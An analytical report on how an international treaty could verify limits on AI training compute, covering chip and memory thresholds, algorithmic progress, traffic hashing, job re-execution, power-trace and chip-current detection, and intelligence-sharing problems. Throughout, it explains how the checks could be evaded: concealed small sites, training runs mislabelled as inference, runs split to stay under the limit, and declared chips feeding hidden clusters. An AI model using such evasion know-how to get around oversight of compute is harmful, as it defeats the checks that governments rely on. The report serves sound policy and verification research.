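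Limiting computing speed to 16 H100-equivalents (H100e) makes forbidden training slow. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit high enough to spare hobbyists but low enough to prevent dangerous training. They may need to reduce it to 8 H100e, although they already expect clusters below 100 H100e to be hard to find.

The current draft limits each site to 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This restricts the size of the model a site can train, because in basic DiLoCo each site must hold a complete copy of the model and other data for training it, which together take up about 14 bytes per parameter. Nvidia's older A100 chips have more memory relative to their speed than H100s. Fifty A100s count as just under 16 H100e but have 4,000 GB, enough to train a model with 250 billion parameters, compared with 91 billion under the memory limit. The version of the draft that Rahman studied had no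 such limit. In the simulation, adding it means that a developer needs about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and raises the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP by about half. It doesn't help enforce the 10^24 FLOP limit, because the cheapest way to exceed that uses ordinary H100s.

**The 25 Gbit/s networking threshold** distinguishes a cluster from separate computers on the internet, since few connections outside data centers are that fast. It hardly restricts DiLoCo, which can work with 250 times less bandwidth. But chips at distant sites would still legally count as one cluster if they shared a job, however slow their connection.

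Inspectors can check speed and memory most easily, because both depend on the model of chip, which appears in sales records. Parshall warns that a determined state could solder extra memory onto its chips, so inspectors might have to test some of them. Networking is harder to control because an owner can add faster equipment after the sale. An inspector could see the equipment during a visit but could not know what was there the week before. It is hardest to show that distant chips are working on the same job, which matters most for distributed training. Without access to the machines, an intelligence service might need an informant or intercepted instructions to show this.

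### How long a threshold lasts

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the amount needed for pre-training halves about every eight months, a fall of nearly threefold a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was five to 14 months, or a yearly fall of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The paper covered models released up to 2023, so the current rate could be outside that range.

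Progress is also uneven. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. In a recent example, Hall reports that Marin, a small team, developed a training recipe within about a year that was 3.6 times faster in practice than its earlier one. The new recipe uses only part of the model for each piece of text, a technique other developers already used, so the gain shows how quickly a small group can catch up rather than how fast the whole field is advancing.

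If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a limit that starts at *L* must fall to *L* / *r*^*t* after *t* years to restrict the same abilities. It must be 100 times lower after ln(100) / ln(*r*) years. The table applies this to a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after 1 year | Limit after 4 years | Time until the limit must be 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
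| 1.5-fold | 6.7 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 11 years |
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 8 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4 years |
| 5.3-fold | 1.9 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 3 years |

Rahman assumed the 1.5-fold rate for a world in which a treaty restricts AI research, after corresponding with the people who wrote the MIRI draft. Nobody has measured how much such restrictions would slow progress.

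The limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall as fast as the compute needed for training. If that fell threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100e would have to drop to a single H100 within about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that if progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

Chips are improving too. Rahman cites an estimate that speed per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year. For hidden sites, speed per watt matters more. According to Parshall, Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB200 servers need about half as much power as H100 servers for the same speed. The two generations came out roughly two years apart, which implies about a 1.4-fold improvement a year. Epoch AI's projection for Google's Omaha site implies about 1.6-fold. At those rates, if satellites can find only sites above 10 MW, the largest site they might miss would grow from 10,000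 H100e to between 54,000 and 105,000 in five years.

The two kinds of progress multiply. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. A hidden 10 MW site with 10,000 H100e would need almost ten months to reach it at 40% utilization. After four years of threefold progress in algorithms and 1.6-fold progress in chips, a new 10 MW site could do it in 13 hours. With algorithms improving 1.5-fold a year and chips only 6%, as Rahman assumes under a treaty, it would take 46 days. (The 6% refers to price, but power use might improve at a similar rate.)

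### Lower limits, slower chips and restricted research

The parties could lower the limit as algorithms improve. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could do this immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after thirty days without the governing council's approval. The United States and China would each have a veto. Negotiators could avoid yearly disputes by writing scheduled reductions into the treaty, so that the limit would fall unless both countries agreed to keep it.

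Choosing a schedule for lowering the limit would be difficult because estimates of progress differ so much. The treaty's staff would test the results of permitted runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and if models of the same size kept improving, the staff would know that the limit was too high. Lowering it would keep the rule up to date, but each reduction would force more businesses to register and leave intelligence services looking for smaller sites.

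Restrictions on chips would be easier to check. Scher and colleagues would ban research into faster or more efficient AI chips and let the governing council limit how many chips factories make each year. A company could design a better chip in secret, but it would need a large factory to mass-produce it, and inspectors would already be counting chips there. The ban would not affect chips that a state hid before the treaty, and better algorithms would let the state train more capable models on them.

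Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict AI research, including work on distributed training and on new training methods for general-purpose systems. They would still allow work on specialized uses such as medical diagnosis. The restriction on distributed training research would come late, because the code for *Agora* is already public and Lidin and colleagues have described their method in detail.

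Research is much harder for an intelligence service to observe than a data center. A few people with a few chips may be able to develop a new algorithm, and a researcher can send it abroad in a short message. Someone improving a medical system may also discover a method that works for general-purpose models. The transformer alone was worth almost two years of average progress. If a government kept such an idea secret, other states would have little sign that their limits had become too high.

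The MIRI draft relies on watching the people who could do this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to developing the most advanced models. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organizations. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues concede that a small group working on a different approach to AI might need only common hardware. Watching human researchers will also reveal less as AI systems take over their work.

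Inspectors could also discover forbidden research by reading the training code of permitted runs. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only approved techniques, so an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that someone had been working on it. A government would be unlikely to use a secret discovery where foreign inspectors could read the code, so this check would mainly catch careless companies.

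### Computing that a training limit can miss

A limit on pre-training does not cover further training of a finished model, which can make it more capable and often requires much less computing. The MIRI draft covers this with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, but that limit would have to apply to the total across successive runs. Otherwise a developer could make ten improvements of just under 10^23 FLOP each.

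Small sites are well suited to post-training. Rahman studied pre-training because it needs the most communication between chips, and considers post-training easier to spread across sites. If satellites and power meters cannot detect the sites used for a long pre-training run, they are even less likely to detect those used for a shorter run on a downloaded model.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by running more computation each time someone uses it, which Rahman notes can partly replace a larger training run. A declared data center with 100,000 H100s performs about 1.2 × 10^27 operations a year at 40% utilization, more than a thousand times the MIRI draft's training limit. None of those operations count toward the limit if the data center only uses models to answer questions.

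In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were probably not capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer by being used. They also warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved, because checking that a data center is not creating a new model is much easier than checking that it is not using an existing model for dangerous research. Models have become far more capable since then, and the leading companies are now trying to automate their own research.

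Among the proposals with numerical limits, only Aguirre's sets a specific cap on inference. Capacity thresholds also restrict inference indirectly, because they limit how many chips someone can use without permission, whatever the chips are doing. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e would violate the MIRI draft even if it only ran a model its owners had downloaded.

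## What inspectors can check inside declared data centers

A state can declare a data center and still exceed a training limit inside it. Satellites can show that the building is operating, but not whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, and a limit on training FLOP depends on that distinction. To tell which, other states need access to the site or special equipment on its hardware. Wasil and colleagues list these methods separately from national technical means.

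The lower the limit on the size of a run, the more of a site's computing inspectors must account for. At a declared site with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP would use 0.08% of the computing the site could do in a year at 40% utilization, so inspectors could rule one out only by accounting for more than 99.9% of that computing. A run of 10^27 FLOP would use 80%, so inspectors could rule one out by confirming that a quarter of the computing went to other things.

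### Counting chips and keeping records

Inspectors would start with chip counts and cameras, which reveal little about the owner's models or customers. A chip count shows the maximum computing the site could do, but not the computing it actually did.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests "compute accounting" to check for forbidden training runs. The operator records what each chip is doing and for how long. Inspectors verify as many of these records as they can, and the operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, and a site with 100,000 chips has 72 million a month. Leaving 1% of a month's hours unverified would therefore allow such a run, and smaller amounts could add up over several months because an operator can save a half-trained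 model and continue training it later.

An operator could also describe a training run as customer service in its records. Inspectors therefore need evidence that the operator cannot change later, and a way to test the records against it.

### Recording traffic and re-running work

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a data center. Every outside connection would pass through a device that calculates a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal its contents. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. If inspectors later asked for a particular piece, the operator could not substitute another, because its hash would not match.

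Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A glass splitter in the cable gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can check that the device is sending only hashes. The device also rewrites message details such as timing, which an operator could otherwise use to send hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

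Recording the traffic that leaves a data center would make a secretly trained model hard to take out of the building, though it would not stop the training itself. A model with 100 billion parameters occupies about 200 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and the operator would have to explain why that much data had left. The method assumes that guards and sensors can prevent anyone from using an unrecorded connection or carrying the model out on a disk. Recording the much faster traffic between chips inside the building would reveal more about what the chips are doing. But Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* says it is still unclear whether the split light signals would need amplifying, and whether factories could make enough of the equipment in time.

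The operator could also keep a forbidden model inside and use it to answer questions. To catch this, inspectors can repeat some of the recorded work and see whether they get the same result. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how:

1. The operator lists what the servers were doing at each time and which hashes belong to each job.
2. Inspectors choose some of the hashes at random.
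3. The operator copies the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the facility. Each side supplies some of these computers.
4. Each side's computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the job using the declared model and code, and test whether the job was allowed.
5. If the two sides' computers agree, they release a short result, such as a list of the jobs that passed.

Inspectors learn whether the sampled jobs matched the operator's description, without seeing the model, the code or the customers' questions.

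The number of jobs inspectors need to repeat depends mainly on what share of the work is false. Suppose the site with 100,000 H100s divides a year's work into a million equal jobs, and 800 of them conceal a run of 10^24 FLOP. As with random inspections of buildings, a 95% chance of finding at least one false job requires a sample of about 3 divided by the false share, or 3 / 0.0008 = 3,750 jobs. This is less than 0.4% of the work, and 375 H100s could repeat it over the year. Smaller jobs would reduce the computing needed. If the same work were divided into 100 million jobs, 80,000 of them false, inspectors would still need to repeat 3,750, but each would be a hundredth of the size, so four H100s would be enough. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take up 80% of the jobs, so repeating two would give a 96% chance of finding a false one.

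Sampling 3,750 jobs a year means checking about ten a day, which could also be enough to catch the run before it ends. If the operator used the whole site, the run would take seven hours, and every job sampled in that time would be false. If it used 1% of the chips, the run would take a month. Inspectors would then sample about 300 jobs, of which 1% would be false, and would again have a 95% chance of catching one. But to stop the seven-hour run, inspectors would need results within hours.

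These figures assume that a repeated job always exposes a false record. In practice, the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, because the chips may add the numbers in a different order. A faulty chip or a software error could also cause a mismatch. Cankaya warns that an operator could explain away cheating as a malfunction, while inspectors who treated every error as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. The parties would need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

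### Recognizing training from power use

The records might also leave out some jobs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much computing the site has done, then checking that the declared jobs add up to that total. Power readings may also show what kind of work the chips are doing.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, published in October 2026, tests whether a facility-wide meter could detect the rise and fall in power use with each training step. The researchers had no power data from a real site, so they simulated it, assuming about one cycle per second. Each simulated site used 90% of its variable power for one main job, either training or inference, and the rest for smaller training jobs. Real training speeds up and slows down, for example when one slow chip delays the others, so the detection program follows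 a rhythm that changes gradually.

From five minutes of readings, the program detected at least 96% of the main training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, because detection fell to 33% with only one. Inspectors would therefore have to fit their own meters. A 1% false alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at every site, so the researchers also combined the readings over a whole day. This produced only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run. Some disguises reduced detection, but the program still caught most disguised runs within a day, and the most effective disguises made training much more expensive.

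The study's main weakness is its simulation. The training part is based on published measurements, but the inference part had to be designed for the study and was not checked against real readings. The program detects a regular rhythm, so repetitive work other than training could also trigger it. Batteries that smooth a site's demand on the grid might hide the rhythm unless inspectors put their meter between the batteries and the chips. The method could help enforce a rule against large training runs at a particular site, but it does not measure a run's size, so it could not distinguish a legal run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP from an illegal one of 2 × 10^24.

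A sensor on each chip gives more detail. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached one to a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23 hours of its electric current. He reports that programs in two earlier studies, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, learned from examples of training and other work, then recognized training with 97–98% accuracy. His own program learned only from examples of permitted work and flagged everything else. It detected all 188 training sessions he inserted into ordinary inference, typically within three seconds.

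The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, sensors on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips or monitor only a few at a time. The initial recording also has to include every kind of permitted activity and nothing else. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the program flagged idleness as a violation almost all the time, which made the mistake obvious. But if an operator secretly trained a model during the initial recording, the program could miss later training without any sign of a problem.

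### Security features on the chips

Some AI chips can run a job in a trusted execution environment, a protected area where the chip's owner cannot read or change the job. The chip can then sign a statement identifying the code and model it is running, without revealing either. The signed statement would be more direct evidence than a power reading.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that current versions do not support jobs that use several AI chips at once, while a leading training run uses hundreds or thousands. Nvidia has said that a later generation will offer broader support. For now, this method is better suited to checking small jobs on one chip.

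Both governments would also need to trust the signed statements. China might suspect that an American company had built in a secret weakness, and the United States might suspect that Chinese engineers had learned to forge the signatures. Cankaya notes that researchers have hidden malicious changes in a chip by altering only its chemical composition, which made the changes nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. He thinks it is a mistake to spend much effort on chips that rival states could both trust, and prefers that each side check the other's results with its own equipment. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about adding a separate secure processor to existing chips, in a casing that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years.

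### Open questions about Plan A's scheme

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would combine several of these methods so that declared chips could be used to answer questions but not to train models. Inspectors would remove the fast network between racks of chips and limit traffic on the slower one. This would leave enough capacity for text questions and answers, which are small, but not for the large updates that racks exchange when training a model together. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar arrangement, in which the chips within each group of 128 are closely connected but the group has only a slow link to the outside. Inspectors could check this arrangement without seeing any code.

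It is unclear how much this would slow training. At 10 megabytes per second, a rack would need 28 hours to send a full update for a model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each. With the compression that Lidin and colleagues used for *Covenant-72B*, it would need about 46 minutes. If the rack trained for five minutes between updates, it would work at about a tenth of its normal speed. The real slowdown could be much greater, because nobody knows how well compressed training works across thousands of racks. Plan A might need far more than a tenfold slowdown. If 0.1% of the world's chips were hidden, training on the declared chips would have to be about a thousand times slower to make them no more useful to a cheater than the hidden ones.

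Some permitted uses need more bandwidth. A model that generates video sends out far more data than a chatbot, and one that controls computers or robots may need to receive video. A limit high enough for these uses would also let through more training updates.

Declared chips could also help a hidden cluster without doing any training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, and producing those attempts is inference. A large declared site could produce these attempts while a much smaller hidden cluster used them to train the model. The hidden cluster would need to send the updated model back, so inspectors would have to limit traffic into the declared site as well as out of it.

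Plan A would also wipe the chips' memory regularly, so that they could not build up the results of secret training. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* explains that inspectors can send enough random numbers to fill the memory and then ask for them back. If all the numbers come back, the memory had no room for anything else. The aim is to do this in minutes, but an early test took about a day for one rack and apparently left more than 100 terabytes of storage unwiped. Keeping the disks outside the racks might cut the time to under an hour.

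Inspectors would then repeat some of the declared work, but the two sides would have to settle who supplies the computers. If the inspectors supply them, they can examine the code, but the operator may fear that the machines will leak its secrets. If the connection were limited to 1,000 bits per second, a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter would take 250 years to leak, but a 10-kilobyte description of a new algorithm would take less than two minutes. If the operator supplies the computers and keeps the code secret, inspectors need another way to recognize training. They might limit how much data and computing may go into each output, because a large training run needs perhaps a million times more of both than a typical answer. It is not yet known whether such a rule would catch every method of training.

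Zero-knowledge proofs could make this choice unnecessary. This cryptographic technique would let an operator prove that an approved model produced an answer without revealing the model. In small experiments, producing a proof took over a million times as long as the original calculation. Inspectors would need proofs for only a tiny sample of answers, which might make the amount of computation manageable, but current methods need more computation as the text gets longer.

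### How soon the methods could be ready

Three reports on verification give different impressions of what is possible now. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates the regulation of computing in data centers as not verifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

| Report | Usable with today's hardware | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
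| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence, though their effectiveness is uncertain | Network recording, power sensors and chip security features, which operators could probably evade until researchers make substantial progress |
| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool computing or share knowledge, but not rules on what data centers compute | Rules on data center computing, which would need purpose-built equipment and a data center that both sides have verified |
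| Scher and Thiergart | Inspections, chip counts and cameras, with greater access in place of missing technology | Most other methods, which need years of research |

Much of the difference comes from their assumptions. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions: a treaty has to cover secret military and intelligence work without exposing it, and developers can train large models across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are worried enough to open their data centers. They think states could probably verify many agreements "even if it is needed very soon", because an inspector who can read the code may not need a device that checks it confidentially. If governments refused that access, Scher and Thiergart would be much closer to Harack and colleagues on what is possible today.

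The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic, listing the split of computing between training and inference among the things states could verify today or in the near future. The power studies published since then support this for cooperative operators, but no one has tested the methods at a large working data center against an operator determined to cheat.

Progress in 2026 suggests that the technology is still some years from use in a treaty. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system that the engineering firm is building to re-run work on one rack of H200s. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month test on 16 H100s at a government-funded institute. The institute's own team will try to defeat the system, and the results will be public even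 if the team succeeds. Lucid Computing reports that the basic algorithms for re-running work have advanced considerably, but that efforts to secure the computers involved and ensure that network recorders are correctly installed are "not on track". It says its own system is not good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has solved how to expand from two servers to 100,000 chips.

### Definitions that depend on access

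Inspectors need the least access to verify a capacity threshold. They only have to count chips, and outsiders can estimate the capacity of large sites without entering them.

Inspectors need equipment inside a data center to enforce a rule about the type of work done there, such as one that allows only inference. Power meters and slow network links may be enough to enforce such a rule against large training runs, and neither requires the operator to reveal its models.

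To enforce a limit on total FLOP, inspectors must also know which operations belonged to which run, and whether a run continued one begun earlier or at another site. Cankaya does not expect checks on a model's total FLOP, or on the shares of training and inference, to be enough against covert development. He wants evidence that identifies every piece of work, partly so that a treaty could also control which models people use and for what purpose. A treaty that limits only compute would not need to control uses, but inspectors would still have to trace individual jobs to check a FLOP total, so the narrower treaty would not save them much work.

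Post-training is the hardest to define and check. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP is 0.008% of a year's work at the site with 100,000 H100s, so inspectors would have to repeat ten times as many jobs as for a 10^24 FLOP run, or about 100 a day. They would also need a hash of the model before and after every run so that they could add up successive improvements to the same model. Since much of the computing in reinforcement learning is inference, the parties would have to decide whether to count the model's attempts at each task or only the calculations that change its parameters.

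## Unequal intelligence services and the use of secret evidence

The same limit can deter one country but not another, because intelligence services differ in what they can detect. Suppose the United States and China would each gain 100 from an undetected violation and lose 50 if the other caught it in time. By the inequality used earlier for nuclear treaties, each will comply only if its chance of being caught in time is above 67%. If Chinese services have an 80% chance of catching an American violation in time, but American services have only a 50% chance of catching a Chinese one, the limit deters the United States but not China.

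Negotiators could raise the limit until both services could detect violations, since larger clusters are easier to find. The weaker service would then determine the limit for everyone. Negotiators could also let the side with the weaker service conduct more inspections. A country with no satellites or informants of its own would have to rely on what others report at almost any limit.

### What the main services can do

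The political scientists Carnegie and Carson write in *Secrets in Global Governance* that the United States leads the world in collecting intelligence. They also credit Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Britain, Germany, France and Israel with strong abilities. Their list relies on a magazine article, and no public ranking measures how well a service could find AI chips.

Congress gave American intelligence about $106 billion for 2024, and the United States shares much of what it collects with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. China does not publish its intelligence budget, but the Pentagon counted more than 359 Chinese surveillance satellites in early 2024, over three times as many as in 2018. China may have the advantage in human intelligence. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that Chinese counterintelligence had killed or imprisoned around 20 CIA informants between 2010 and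 2012.

France, Germany and Italy have their own military imaging satellites, and the European Union runs a center in Spain that analyzes satellite images for its members. Most smaller states depend on allies, but a few have valuable records. The Dutch government can ask ASML where its lithography machines went, Taiwan can count chips at the packaging plants, and Malaysia can check which servers passed through its ports.

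Chinese analysts also benefit from American openness. They can read American building permits, local newspapers and company announcements, which helped Epoch AI find most of the sites in its catalog. American analysts have fewer such sources in China. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, report that the United States worried about the same disadvantage with the Soviet Union and therefore favored inspections, which Moscow resisted. But openness mostly exposes commercial sites. A classified American project would not publish its plans, so Chinese services might find it almost as hard to detect as American services would find a Chinese one.

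### Commercial images and shared monitoring centers

Commercial satellite images narrow the gap between strong and weak intelligence services in detecting large sites. Any government can buy the images Epoch AI uses. One set covering all of China would cost about $144 million, which a medium-sized country could afford. The images are much less useful for sites below about 10 MW, where countries with good informants and intercepts keep their advantage.

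Buyers of commercial satellite images also depend on the seller's government. In March 2025, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through a U.S. government program. A country that relied on such images to check American compliance would take a similar risk, unless it also bought from companies in other countries.

A shared center could offer some protection against this. In 1978 France proposed an international satellite agency to monitor arms agreements. A United Nations study found the idea feasible, but neither superpower supported it and the agency was never created. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization already sends all its members data from one worldwide network of sensors and leaves them to decide what the data mean, although the treaty is not in force.

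An AI center could do the same with satellite images, customs records and chip registers. Small states would then have the same evidence about large sites as everyone else. They would still lack the intercepts and informants' reports needed to find small sites, because intelligence services would be reluctant to share that material.

### When inspections reveal too much

Inspections could make up for a weak intelligence service, but they may also expose military secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit arms. In their model, one state might secretly arm while another monitors it. An agreement must meet two requirements:

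- **Transparency:** Monitoring must be good enough to deter the first state from cheating.
- **Security:** Monitoring must not reveal so much that the second state would rather exploit the information, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

A treaty needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the security of the state being monitored. For example, if deterrence requires an 80% chance of detection, but a state can safely allow only enough access for a 60% chance, no agreement is possible. If satellites and spies already provide an 80% chance, the two states can do without inspections.

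In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Monitoring could then be perfect, so cheating would achieve no more than arming without an agreement, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. This result assumes that the monitoring state can still respond as quickly as before. After a long halt in AI development, it might have lost the staff and equipment it needed to catch up.

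Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit the model well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They never agreed to limits on armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were.

Iraq had a more dangerous version of the problem after 1991. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons programs, but that office also protected him from assassination. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these places, which American officials took as a sign that it was hiding weapons, when it had none.

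AI data centers combine permitted and sensitive work in a similar way. Daley points out that an inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites its military uses. Governments might therefore accept inspections of commercial data centers but exclude military ones. Similarly, according to Coe and Vaynman, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. If an AI treaty exempted military data centers, they would be an obvious place for a forbidden training run.

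### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Better sensors and software could let states learn more with less access, but Daley argues that they can also make this problem worse. Software that finds a forbidden training run in a set of records might also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computers are. The other side could keep the records and analyze them again years later with a more capable AI system, so a government deciding what to share today would have to guess what could be learned from it in the future.

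He describes a cycle:

1. A government fears spying and restricts the information it provides.
2. With less information, the other side is less sure that the government is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter verification.
4. Stricter verification requires more access, which makes the government more afraid of spying.

Progress in AI could speed up this cycle by helping analysts extract secrets and by making the agreed compute limits out of date. Daley does not measure either effect, so his argument shows that better monitoring could make an agreement less likely, not that it usually would. A better satellite that found hidden sites without inspections could still make an agreement easier, as satellites did for SALT I.

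### Narrower inspections and jointly built equipment

The INF Treaty is good evidence that negotiators can escape this cycle. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. American officials later realized that they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors would gain access to sensitive American factories.

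In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, they proposed intrusive inspections at only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides accepted the risk that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger, concluding that their generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence, and without that change better equipment might not have been enough.

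AI inspectors could use a similar approach at declared sites. With the traffic recorders and isolated computers described earlier, they could check whether a job matched its description without seeing the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says confidential checks of extremely sensitive work would require serious investment in data center security.

Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check what inspectors have collected, kept and passed on, which he calls "filterability". Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he notes that nobody has shown this would work for a whole treaty against a hostile government. By contrast, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside laboratory staff, question them and examine the hardware by hand. That would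 make cheating at declared sites much harder, but it is the kind of access a government would be least willing to allow at a military data center.

Rivals may trust equipment more if they have built or tested it together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes verification as a suitable subject for joint research. Its precedent is the 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

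In November 2026, Shih and colleagues, a group of researchers from the two countries, described three complementary approaches to checking claims about AI, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They also discussed how to develop verification technology that both countries could trust. They say practical arrangements will need more research and testing, and the involvement of governments and industry.

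Narrow inspections work best at places the inspectors already know about. They do not help find undeclared clusters, so finding those would still depend mainly on national intelligence. A challenge inspection of a secret military building could expose whatever else was inside, and using intelligence as evidence could also reveal secrets.

### Violations that a service cannot reveal

An intelligence service may discover a violation but be unwilling to say how. Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. Publishing the evidence could persuade other countries to act, but it could also help the violator work out how the service obtained it. The violator could then change its communications, hide the site better or arrest the informant. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons program. American officials recognized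 that publishing this intelligence would help other countries stop Pakistan, but they kept it secret.

When the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, it won support at home and abroad. The following year, the director of the CIA wrote that public disclosures about the crisis had damaged the country's ability to collect intelligence. This problem would be worse with a covert AI project of only 50 staff, because if the accusing government announced the exact number of chips at the site, investigators looking for the source might need to question only the few people who knew it.

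If a government removes the revealing details, Carnegie and Carson point out, the remaining evidence can look like a bare assertion from a party with an interest in being believed. The false claims about Iraq in 2002 gave other countries good reason to be suspicious. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* gives another reason for silence. Publicizing violations shows everyone how common cheating is and how threatening it may be, which can weaken the rules that disclosure was meant to defend.

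*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that international organizations can help by keeping intelligence secret. A government could show its evidence to a few trusted officials, who would check it and publish only their conclusions. The paper examines this idea for the IAEA and finds that members shared more intelligence after the agency became better at protecting it, and that undeclared nuclear facilities became less common.

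Such an arrangement also combines the strengths of national agencies and international inspectors. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) explains that national agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to visit the site and confirm or disprove the accusation.

This approach would be harder to use for a treaty led by the United States and China. One of Carnegie and Carson's interviewees said that members of his international organization expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but that the systems were still useful because they kept almost everyone else out. Under an AI treaty, the accused state might be the one most likely to break in.

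### Eleven years over one missile

The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile shows how slowly secret evidence can lead to action. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The dates below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | The United States notices Russian activity that raises concerns |
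| Late 2011 | The Obama administration begins telling members of Congress |
| 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia of a violation, without giving its evidence |
| November 2016 | The treaty's Special Verification Commission meets but makes no progress |
| December 2016 | Russia apparently deploys the missile |
| Late 2017 | The United States publishes the missile's Russian name |
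| October 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States will withdraw |
| November 2018 | American intelligence explains how Russia disguised the tests |
| February 2019 | The United States gives formal notice |
| August 2019 | The withdrawal takes effect |

The violation was hard to show because each test could look legal on its own. Coats explained in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation* that Russia first fired the missile well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher on the ground. Analysts could recognize the violation only if they knew that both sets of tests used the same missile.

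Russia denied any wrongdoing and kept asking for more information, which Coats interpreted as an attempt to learn how the United States had found out. Russia did not admit that the missile existed until Washington published its name, and then said that its range was within the limit. In January 2019, Russia offered to put the missile on display, but American officials replied that they could not determine its range by looking at it. An inspector counting the chips in a hidden data center would have a similar problem, because the count would not show what the chips had already computed.

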